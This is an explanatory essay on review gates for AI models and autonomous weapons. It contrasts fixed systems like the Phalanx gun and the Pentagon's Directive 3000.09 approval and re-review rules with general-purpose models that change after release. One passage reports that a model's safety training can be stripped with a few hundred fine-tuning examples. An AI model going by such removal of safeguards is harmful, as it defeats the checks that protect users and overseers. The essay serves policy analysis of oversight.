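# Pre-deployment review gates for AI systems whose capabilities change after release

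## What a review gate is and what makes a system bounded

A review gate is a point that a system may not pass until named reviewers have examined specified evidence and given their approval. Public authorities have long required such gates for products whose failure can kill people, such as medicines and aircraft. Gates for AI models are newer. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers of the most capable models assess the risks before deployment, and that the results determine whether a model is deployed and with which safeguards.

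The older kind of gate suits a machine like the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the U.S. Navy mounts on ships to shoot down missiles that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx can search for a threat, track it, fire and check whether it has destroyed the target, all by itself. Its autonomy is considerable but narrow, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists its targets as anti-ship cruise missiles and fixed-wing aircraft at short range. The gun was tested operationally aboard a single ship, USS Bigelow, in 1977, and production began the next year. Someone approving it based on those tests could know what it would shoot at and where it would be mounted, and could expect the guns on later ships to match the one tested.

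A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is less fixed after release. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that on 10 September 2025 the company launched a tool that lets its model Claude retrieve the full contents of web pages and PDF documents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for late 2026 describe an update to GPT-6 Pro, which subscribers already had. The update improved the model's use of tools and let several agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) work on parts of a job in parallel. Suppose a panel had approved a model for release in August after testing it without any web tool. By mid-September, many customers would be using the model with a tool that the panel had not tested.

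### The seven parts of a gate

Every review gate has seven parts, though the people who set it up may not have specified all of them. A restaurant permit illustrates these parts, but the details vary by town.

The *trigger* is the event that activates the gate. For the restaurant, it is opening to the public, so the owner may buy ovens and cook for friends beforehand but may not serve a paying customer. The choice of trigger determines what the gate can prevent. An AI company that reviews a model only at release, when people outside the company can first use it, has no gate before internal deployment (the company's own use of the model), which may start much earlier.

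The *evidence* is what reviewers must examine before they decide. A health inspector, for example, measures the temperature of a restaurant's fridges rather than accepting the owner's assurance that they are cold. The *decision-maker* is the person or body with the power to refuse, in this case the inspector rather than the chef, who wants to open.

The *scope of approval* is the configuration, uses and conditions that the approval covers. The restaurant's permit covers one kitchen, at one address, cooking the sort of food that the owner described. It does not cover a second branch, even with the same recipes. *Re-review triggers* are the changes or events that make an earlier approval insufficient. Switching to raw fish requires a new inspection, but hanging new curtains does not. Reasonable people will differ on many changes between these two, such as adding a second fryer or a delivery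 service. If the town sets the threshold too low, its inspectors will spend their time on minor changes, and if it sets the threshold too high, small changes can accumulate without anyone inspecting the result.

*Exceptions* come in two forms. An exemption excuses a whole class of cases from review in advance, as when a town requires no permit for school bake sales. A waiver is an authorised official's decision to skip a required review in a particular case, such as letting a relief kitchen open uninspected after a flood. The remaining part is *monitoring and withdrawal*, which covers checks after approval and the power to revoke it. Inspectors, for example, visit kitchens unannounced and can close them. This power is useful because a kitchen has physical premises and the inspectors know where they are.

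The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before fielding (making them available for operational use). It has all seven parts, including an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, as the Phalanx does.

### What makes a system bounded

A system is bounded if reviewers approve it for a described configuration, task and operating environment. Three conditions make such a description possible, and a different part of the gate depends on each.

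The configuration has to be frozen, meaning that what goes into use is what the reviewers examined, and it stays the same until somebody deliberately replaces it. The system can still be upgraded. The Navy has kept upgrading the Phalanx, first installing the Block 0 configuration in 1980, Block 1 in 1988 and Block 1B in 1999. Block 1B would matter to a reviewer because it added an electro-optic sensor, roughly a stabilised camera, that let the Phalanx engage small fast boats and helicopters as well as the missiles and fixed-wing aircraft in the earlier description. But the change had a name and a date, so anyone holding a test report can check whether it describes the block on the ship and whether the evidence still applies.

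Testers must also be able to list the system's uses and surroundings. They cannot fire at every missile in every kind of weather, but they can list the kinds of missile, the ranges and the sea conditions, and try a sample of each. A reviewer can then use the list to specify the uses and conditions the approval covers, which makes it possible to tell when a crew is using the gun outside them.

One organisation also has to control changes. A new block reaches a ship because the Navy has decided to install it, so somebody always knows that a change is coming, and a reviewer can tell that person to wait. Without such a person, the re-review triggers bind nobody.

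Systems can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and an AI system can meet all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) uses the term "narrow AI" for a model or system that performs only one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or classifying animal species. A chess program that its maker never changes after release meets all three conditions, but one that keeps training on its customers' games does not, even though it is also narrow.

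### How developers make, release and test a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks and that companies can build into many products. How well the three conditions apply to it depends on how developers make and distribute it.

*Training* is the process that gives a model its abilities. Developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts it when it makes mistakes. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

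*Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Together they make up the model, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Engineers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so reviewers have no specification that lists them. Even developers often struggle to predict which new abilities will appear.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training used. A medical supplier might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. A developer may also fine-tune its own released model to keep it up to date without paying to repeat the original training.

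A *harness*, also called scaffolding, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. A new harness can widen what the product can do without changing the weights, as with Anthropic's web tool. Bengio and colleagues separate the model from the system for this reason. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. They also report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from work after the first stage of training and from extra computing power during use, and less from size alone.

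*Access* to a model takes two main forms. A developer can keep the weights on computers it controls and let people send requests through an app or a programming interface (an API). It can then watch for misuse and roll out a fix to everyone at once. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Some forms of access fall in between, such as a service that lets customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights.

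*Capability evaluation* is the systematic testing of what a model can do, before or after release, using tasks such as exam questions, programming problems or searches for security flaws in software. Testers run a particular version of the weights in a particular harness, and the score strictly applies only to that combination. Bengio and colleagues caution that even for that combination, pre-deployment results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

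### What a general-purpose model lacks

The most obvious thing missing is a frozen configuration. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes providers make to a deployed model into three layers. In the model layer, the weights change through more training or compression that makes them cheaper to run. In the system layer, the provider changes what surrounds the weights: the standing instructions sent with every request, the filters, the tools, or the routing that decides which model answers. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API, and switches from one model to another mid-conversation. In their reading, most governance rules apply to the weights, while many of the changes happen elsewhere.

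A model's name is a poor guide to which version is in service. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024, but the name has referred to several successive versions. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a way for customers to keep using one fixed version, and only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in the safety documents. Six also had terms of service restricting benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage outsiders from trying to verify this.

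One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The result therefore concerns what outsiders can verify. It does not prove that any company served a different model from the one it had evaluated, and a regulator who can inspect internal records might well be able to match the served model to the evaluated one.

Outsiders without that power have to rely on inference. *GardenBench* (2026) presents a small set of tests cheap enough to run on models every day. In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly between the 26th and the 27th, and on the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. The timing suggests that the change may have caused the dip, but a slight dip in a nine-day trial could also be noise, and the scores don't identify what OpenAI changed.

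No one can list every use of a general-purpose AI model, either. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that developers offer these models through channels that are not tied to any one industry. Customers then build them into all sorts of products, possibly including safety-critical ones. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in everyday life, for work and learning, according to Bengio and colleagues, who use the term "open-ended domains" for settings where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. A reviewer can still define a scope of approval for one product. For example, a hospital that takes a fixed version of a model, gives it two tools and uses it only to book appointments has built something fairly close to a bounded system. Approval of that booking system does not cover anyone else's use of the same weights.

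The form of access matters most for control over changes. A developer that keeps its weights behind a service still decides on most changes, though customers add their own harnesses and some fine-tune the model. A developer that publishes its weights loses that control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that a model's safety training can be removed with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. When a customer tries this through a company's fine-tuning service, the company can detect it and cut the customer off. With published weights it can do neither. A model that passed its evaluation may then have modified versions that would have failed, and there is no procedure for testing them before somebody uses them. A reviewer still has the power to stop a model's use, but has no list of the many places where copies are running.

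Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2023, when they proposed that developers repeat the risk assessment if significant new information about a released model's capabilities emerges. They named new techniques for enhancing finished models as one reason the risk might change. Their proposal requires someone to notice the new information and a rule for deciding whether it is significant. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current frameworks often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a change calls for a new evaluation. Reviewers can vouch only for what they have examined, so it is unclear how much their approval is worth after the system changes.

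## How the Pentagon decides whether an autonomous weapon may be built and fielded

The U.S. Department of Defense (the Pentagon) reviews autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and replaced with a longer version in January 2023. The White House ordered another update in June 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts many weapons with considerable autonomy from these approvals, so a programme starts by working out which kind of weapon it has.

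### Who chooses the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, the system can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

The Israeli Harpy drone fits this definition. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen describes how it circles over an area for up to nine hours, listening for signals that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects one, it flies to the source and attacks without anyone approving that particular strike. Allen uses the Harpy, which is decades old, to show that a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. Using AI to improve a missile's flight path does not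 affect its classification, because steering towards a target is different from choosing it.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets and fires on them unless a human supervisor intervenes. The supervisor can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

An operator has to select the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, either an individual target or a "specific target group". The weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further help after launch, are also semi-autonomous. Their crews have to follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will pick up only the chosen target.

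A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Without that exclusion, an operator could "select" every tank of one model in a country, and a weapon that searched for them would still count as semi-autonomous.

The classification also depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, even if the hardware can do more. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to attack. Used that way, the drones are semi-autonomous. But if a weapon has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, the department treats it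 as autonomous when deciding whether it needs review.

### The four exemptions

The directive includes a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. Weapons covered by an earlier approval are exempt, as are four other categories.

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, whether or not they are lethal.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend ships, vehicles, aircraft or installations with people in them. To qualify, they may attack only equipment, not people, and only to stop attacks that leave very little time to react or involve more incoming weapons than the defenders could otherwise handle.

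Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels are also exempt, again only when they target materiel. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, pointed out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the new text's exemption lacks the condition about urgent or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the exemption could apply broadly. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, he imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If the dog wandered near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, it could fight them without any senior official having approved the cannon.

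The remaining exemption doesn't require a supervisor and covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

An exempt weapon still goes through the department's ordinary acquisition process and still needs rigorous testing and a legal review. The programme must also record why the weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre thinks this paperwork matters because nothing in the acquisition process previously required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the senior review.

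Suppose the Navy wants a new gun to do the Phalanx's job on a frigate with 200 sailors aboard. Like the Phalanx, it finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself, while an operator watches a screen and can stop it. The gun is autonomous because the operator does not choose which missile to hit. But it is exempt from senior approval because the operator supervises it, it fires only at equipment, a missile attack leaves seconds to react, and the ship has a crew. The programme records those reasons and proceeds. It would need senior approval if the designers removed the operator's ability to stop the gun, or if the Navy decided to use it against vehicles on shore.

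### The officials who approve a weapon

A programme with no exemption sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins: that under secretary, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the U.S. military. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

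Formal development of the largest programmes begins only at a decision point called Milestone B. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review, at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology and reduce its risks. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive did not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense reported that this work includes laboratory research and field experiments, and that even the most advanced autonomous weapon programmes were still at that stage. Engineers can therefore build and try out an experimental weapon before any senior official has reviewed it.

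A programme can't field an autonomous weapon on the same basis as it builds one. Fielding requires a later approval and includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a programme can't avoid that approval by calling its weapon experimental.

The 2023 directive also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the officials. Its members, all government employees or serving military, come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the Joint Staff, and the department's lawyers, operational testers and AI specialists. A military service can ask the group's advice on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might come up, but the group cannot approve or refuse anything. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, describes its purpose as making sure that senior officials have the evidence they need. Kallenborn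 thought its usefulness would depend heavily on who sat on it, because the questions are technical and vary so much between weapons.

### What the reviewers must verify

The officials have to verify seven things at each stage. The two lists overlap, but each also has items that the other lacks.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that they can do so, and can use the weapon with care and within the law |
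| Time and area | By design, the weapon finishes attacks within the intended limits, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using the weapon take account of it | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Safety and security measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes in the environment, data and use |
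| Testing | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
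| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist for following the department's AI ethics principles | Deployment and use will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, reviewers mostly judge a design and a set of plans, and they can object while the design is still relatively easy to change. Before fielding, they need evidence that engineers have tested the weapon and installed safeguards, and that crews know how to use it.

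Even officers working on autonomous weapons have misunderstood the requirement for human judgment. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for defences against drones said that department policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's Allen replied that no such rule existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that human judgment over the use of force means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, concludes that it contains only enemy armour and launches a weapon that will search it for 20 minutes might have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody approves the final shot.

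The directive does not define how much judgment is "appropriate". A 2018 U.S. government white paper called the term flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who will determine it. For weapons that go through the senior review, the three officials in effect decide this case by case. This makes the rule adaptable, but outsiders can't easily predict what the officials would refuse.

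The limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within them has to break off or get further instructions from an operator. Scharre reads this as ruling out any autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. The limits have to match what the commander and operator intend, so a weapon that searched a large province for a day could satisfy this requirement if it reliably stopped when and where it was supposed to.

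When reviewers assess the risk to non-targets, they consider the weapon together with its planned use, because a target-recognition method that is safe over open sea may be dangerous over a town. The list for fielding has no separate item for this risk or for the limits on time and area, so reviewers at that stage have to assess them through the test results and the legal review.

Testing has to include an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, such as jamming the weapon's signals or setting out decoys. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The department adds that this does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible by never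 attacking anything.

Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in service. The review therefore allows for changes after approval, although a correction may require further tests and a larger change may require a new approval.

Lawyers, in coordination with the department's General Counsel, review each weapon twice for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The preliminary review lets them raise problems before formal development, and they must finish the full review before the weapon is fielded.

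### A munition that searches for one model of tank

Suppose the Army proposes a small flying munition. Before launch, an operator chooses one model of enemy tank and a square search area ten kilometres on each side. The munition searches the area for up to 30 minutes and dives on the first tank of that model it recognises.

The munition is autonomous under the directive because it picks out the individual tank. The manufacturer might argue that the operator has already selected the target, but the operator has selected only a type of target, which is not a specific target group. Adding an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need the senior review because it is lethal and searches for tanks instead of defending anything.

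Before formal development, the officials would ask what the munition does after 30 minutes or at the edge of the square, how it distinguishes the tank from a civilian vehicle of similar shape, and whether the plan for using it includes checking the square for civilians. They would also need a test plan that covers decoys and jamming. Before fielding, they would look at how the munition had performed in those tests and whether ordinary crews understood its limits. The ability to reprogram it quickly would matter if, for example, it had dived at a combine harvester during a trial.

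A small change in how the operator selects targets could remove the need for this review. If the operator watched live video, selected six particular tanks at a crossroads and sent the munition to attack only those, the munition would be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt.

The boundary is less clear when the targets move. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. The department's definition requires a discrete group but does not specify how long a group remains discrete or how far its members may spread out. Two munitions with nearly identical hardware could thus face very different levels of scrutiny, depending on what their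 makers expect operators to select.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

For weapons that need the senior review, the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 text listed five requirements before formal development and six before fielding. In 2023 the department added a requirement on risk to non-targets before development and one on AI ethics at both stages. It also extended the limit on time to cover geographic area, and added monitoring and rapid reprogramming to existing fielding requirements. The 2012 text did not define "specific target group", so under it the maker of the tank-hunting munition would have had a better chance of arguing that one model of tank was specific enough.

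At the same time, the department let more weapons skip the review. It added an exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels to the three in the 2012 text, and widened the one for weapons that defend people. Under the old version, as Scharre reads it, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended, who could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The new version allows the weapon to be elsewhere, connected through a network.

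Breaking Defense warned that if the network failed, the weapon could still fire even though the remote operator could not see what was happening or give orders. That might save lives if an enemy jammed the network before attacking, but people might die if the weapon fired in error, as the Army's Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon still requires that operators be able to intervene, so a weapon that could lose its only supervisor does not clearly qualify for the exemption. The directive does not explain how a programme should deal with this.

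The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start selecting new targets if communications failed. The department dropped that provision in 2023. However, a weapon designed to select new targets after losing its link would arguably have an autonomous mode, and so would need the senior review.

Some of the wording also became softer. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, while in 2023 they had to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons would do so. Human Rights Watch objected that the department had deleted references to "loss of control" of a weapon. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

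Human Rights Watch's objection to the department's new definition of an unintended engagement is weaker. The old definition covered force that damaged people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the new one covers force against such people or objects. Human Rights Watch feared that this change would leave out indirect harm to civilians, but both definitions expressly include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so the new one still covers at least some of that harm.

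### Does the 2023 version restrain these weapons?

In the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core of the directive as unchanged. Others thought the changes would matter in practice. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) accepted that the ethics principles had made the requirements stricter in some respects, but argued that the clearer procedure gave weapon designers a road map to approval, since they could work through the requirements one by one. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

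Kahn also considered the new version clearer, but she welcomed the clarity. In her account, some department leaders had treated the 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, although it neither banned nor authorised any particular type. She thought a clear procedure corrected that mistake and showed which weapons needed closer scrutiny.

Kahn and Klare therefore disagree less about the procedure than about whether making it easier to follow is good. If officers had been avoiding autonomous weapons because they misread the old policy, explaining it properly would remove a restraint that the department had never intended to impose.

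Human Rights Watch wanted the United States to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. A better review would not meet that demand, because officials could still approve those weapons.

The directive's text gives some support to both sides, because the department now requires more evidence for the weapons it reviews but also exempts more weapons from review. The directive does not require the three officials to refuse any particular kind of weapon, so how much it restrains the department depends largely on what they accept as "appropriate" judgment, "acceptable" risk and "sufficient" confidence.

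## What happens when an approved weapon is changed

Senior officials approve a weapon as it stands when they review it, but engineers may keep changing it for decades. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs both senior approvals again if the change is large enough. A smaller change requires new tests and sometimes a lawyer's review, but not senior approval. Whoever judges the size of a change therefore determines whether the weapon goes back to senior officials.

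### The "substantially differ" rule

The U.S. Department of Defense requires a new senior review when a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon "substantially" differs from the original in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures. The difference must also put the new version outside what the officials approved.

That second condition makes the wording of the first approval very important. Suppose officials approved the tank-hunting munition for use against "enemy tanks in open country". An update that lets it recognise a second model of tank would probably fall within that approval. If they had approved it for use against only one named model of tank, the same update would probably fall outside the approval.

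The directive gives no examples of substantial differences. The table applies the five headings to the munition, assuming the officials approved it for one model of tank in open country.

| What changes | Probably within the approval | Probably outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | A correction to how the munition estimates its remaining battery | A new method of recognising tanks |
| Missions | Attacking tanks in retreat as well as tanks on the advance | Patrolling a border in peacetime |
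| Environments | Similar farmland in a neighbouring region | A town |
| Targets | The same tank with extra fuel drums on the back | Lorries |
| Expected countermeasures | More of the decoys that testers used | A kind of jamming that testers never tried |

Hardware is not one of the five listed features, so a new camera or a bigger battery matters only if it changes one of them. If the Phalanx gun had needed senior approval, the sensor that the Navy added in Block 1B would have mattered because it let the crew engage boats and helicopters.

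The entry on countermeasures is unusual because an enemy can change them without anyone modifying the weapon. If the enemy covers its tanks with a new kind of netting, the munition may perform much worse than it did in its tests. But the rule applies to modified versions, so the netting does not by itself require a new review of an unmodified munition. The department relies on monitoring to catch that kind of change.

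Engineers can also turn an older weapon into an autonomous one, for example by giving a remotely operated gun software that picks its own targets. Because the gun has no earlier senior approval, it needs both approvals unless one of the exemptions applies.

### Who decides whether a difference is substantial

The organisation that owns the weapon is the first to judge whether a change needs approval. The directive makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting any weapon that needs approval. They don't have to consult the working group first, and the directive doesn't require a programme to tell the three approving officials about a change it considers minor.

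The directive also requires less paperwork here than for exemptions, since a programme doesn't have to record its reasons for treating a new version as covered by an earlier approval. Engineers keep records of design changes anyway, so an investigator could probably reconstruct the decision later, but by then the new version might be in service.

The directive also doesn't specify what evidence the programme needs or how big a difference has to be to require a new review. Suppose engineers retrain the munition's recognition software, and it now finds 97% of the tanks in a test set instead of 95%, but mistakes combine harvesters for tanks slightly more often. A programme manager could honestly call this a modest improvement to an approved algorithm, but an official who had worried about harvesters during the first review might want to see it again.

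It makes sense to let the service decide whether a change needs a new senior review, because its engineers know the weapon best and some of the department's most senior officials can't examine every software correction. But the service also wants the weapon delivered on time, and a new review would delay it.

The rule does offer some protection against gradual drift, because a changed weapon is compared with the one officials approved rather than with the previous version. Ten updates that each look trivial could therefore add up to a substantial difference. For this to work, somebody has to keep the original description and compare every new version with it.

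### Tests after a change

Changes that the senior officials don't review must still be tested, including changes to semi-autonomous and exempt weapons. After initial operational testing, in which military users try the weapon under realistic conditions, testers must check that any further change has not degraded the weapon's critical safety features.

In regression testing, software engineers repeat earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. The 2012 directive used this term, but the 2023 version instead requires testers to use the best means the department has, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The munition's critical features would include the 30-minute limit and the edge of the search area. A change to the camera software shouldn't affect the timer, but the two may share a processor, so the testers run the timer tests again.

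The tests must also identify any new "operating state". The directive defines this as a variable or vector (a set of values) that reflects the status of the system. In practice it might be something like "searching" or "attacking". A state transition matrix is a table of the moves that the system can make from one state to another. A simple one for the munition might look like this:

| From | To ready | To searching | To tracking | To attacking | To disarmed |
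|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Searching | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| Disarmed | No | No | No | No | – |

Each of the five states could in principle lead to any of the other four, which gives 20 possible transitions. The munition's designers allow seven and forbid the other thirteen. Testers care about the forbidden ones too, because a munition that jumped straight from searching to attacking might dive at something it had barely seen.

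Suppose an update lets the munition land and wait when it finds no tank, then take off again later. "Waiting" is a sixth state, and six states allow 6 × 5 = 30 transitions. The update adds as many as ten of these, five into waiting and five out of it. In general, a system with *n* states has up to *n*(*n* − 1) transitions, and adding a state creates as many as 2*n* more. Testers would particularly want to know that the munition can't go from waiting to attacking without searching and tracking again, since a school bus might have parked nearby while it waited.

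The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how much of this testing to require. Each new or revised state gets additional tests suited to it, and a change to the matrix may mean repeating operational tests on the whole weapon. The waiting munition might also have to go back to the senior officials, because it could now stay in the area far longer than the 30 minutes they approved.

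All this depends on engineers being able to list the states. Even for a conventional machine, the list grows quickly as they describe its status in more detail. Ten independent on/off settings produce 1,024 combinations and more than a million possible transitions between them. Engineers keep the number manageable by grouping combinations that behave alike, which they can do because they designed the modes and know what each one is for.

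Software that learns from examples is harder to describe this way. The Congressional Research Service says machine learning, for example, could change a weapon's operating state and so require new tests. But retraining may also change the weapon's behaviour without creating a new state. The munition with retrained recognition software still moves between the same five states according to the same matrix, but it now treats different objects as tanks. The general duty to test any change still applies, but the matrix doesn't help testers find the objects that the munition now misidentifies, so they have to try it on a large and varied sample.

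### Changes in the field

A weapon can become less safe when its surroundings change. For example, a unit might take a munition tested only in summer to a snow-covered front where the tanks are white. Once a weapon is in use, the military service that owns it has to keep monitoring for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

The directive connects monitoring to further testing more clearly than to further approval. It doesn't specify how bad results must be before the three officials have to review the weapon again, and it sets no expiry date for approvals. A service that discovered the problem with snow would have to test the munition, and might then fix it or keep it out of snowy areas. Whether the senior officials heard about it would depend on whether the fix amounted to a substantial difference.

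The generals and admirals who run U.S. operations in each region must use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, crew training and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. They must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption, unless the senior officials have specifically approved this. Without that approval, a commander can't use the Navy's exempt ship-defence gun against lorries along the shore, even if the software would allow it.

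This restriction covers use as well as modification. A commander could break it by moving a weapon to a new job without changing its code. The restriction works partly because the weapon's users belong to the same chain of command as the people who approved it, so they can face discipline for ignoring the limits.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers who review a weapon consider, for example, whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at military targets. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result.

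More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the Pentagon as a treaty obligation. The Pentagon instead reviews weapons under its own policy, which has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol. Directive 3000.09 applies that policy to the acquisition, procurement or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not qualify "modification" with "substantially" here, so a change too small to need review by the senior officials may still need legal review.

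Article 36 does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2006 guide to these reviews, counts an existing weapon as new if its function has changed or if it is modified after passing review. Under the function test, most security patches would not need a review, but an update that lets a weapon attack a new class of target would. Updates to recognition software are harder to classify because they change which targets the weapon selects without changing its stated function.

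A weapon that keeps learning during use is harder still to review, because it may change between one attack and the next. One solution is to stop the learning before the review, so that the lawyers examine the same version the troops will use. Engineers can then train a new version separately and submit it for review, but the weapon in use can't adapt to an enemy's new tactics by itself. Another proposal is to let the weapon learn within fixed limits and repeat the review throughout its service life, but between reviews it might behave in ways that no lawyer has considered.

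In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that changed its own criteria for identifying targets during a battle would have trouble meeting that standard. But the recommendation is not binding law, and Article 36 has no special rule for machines that learn.

### The counter-drone memorandum of 2026

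The rules described so far concern when a weapon needs another review. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on when systems that detect or stop drones must not be reviewed again. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to remove bottlenecks such as slow safety reviews and delays in allocating radio frequencies.

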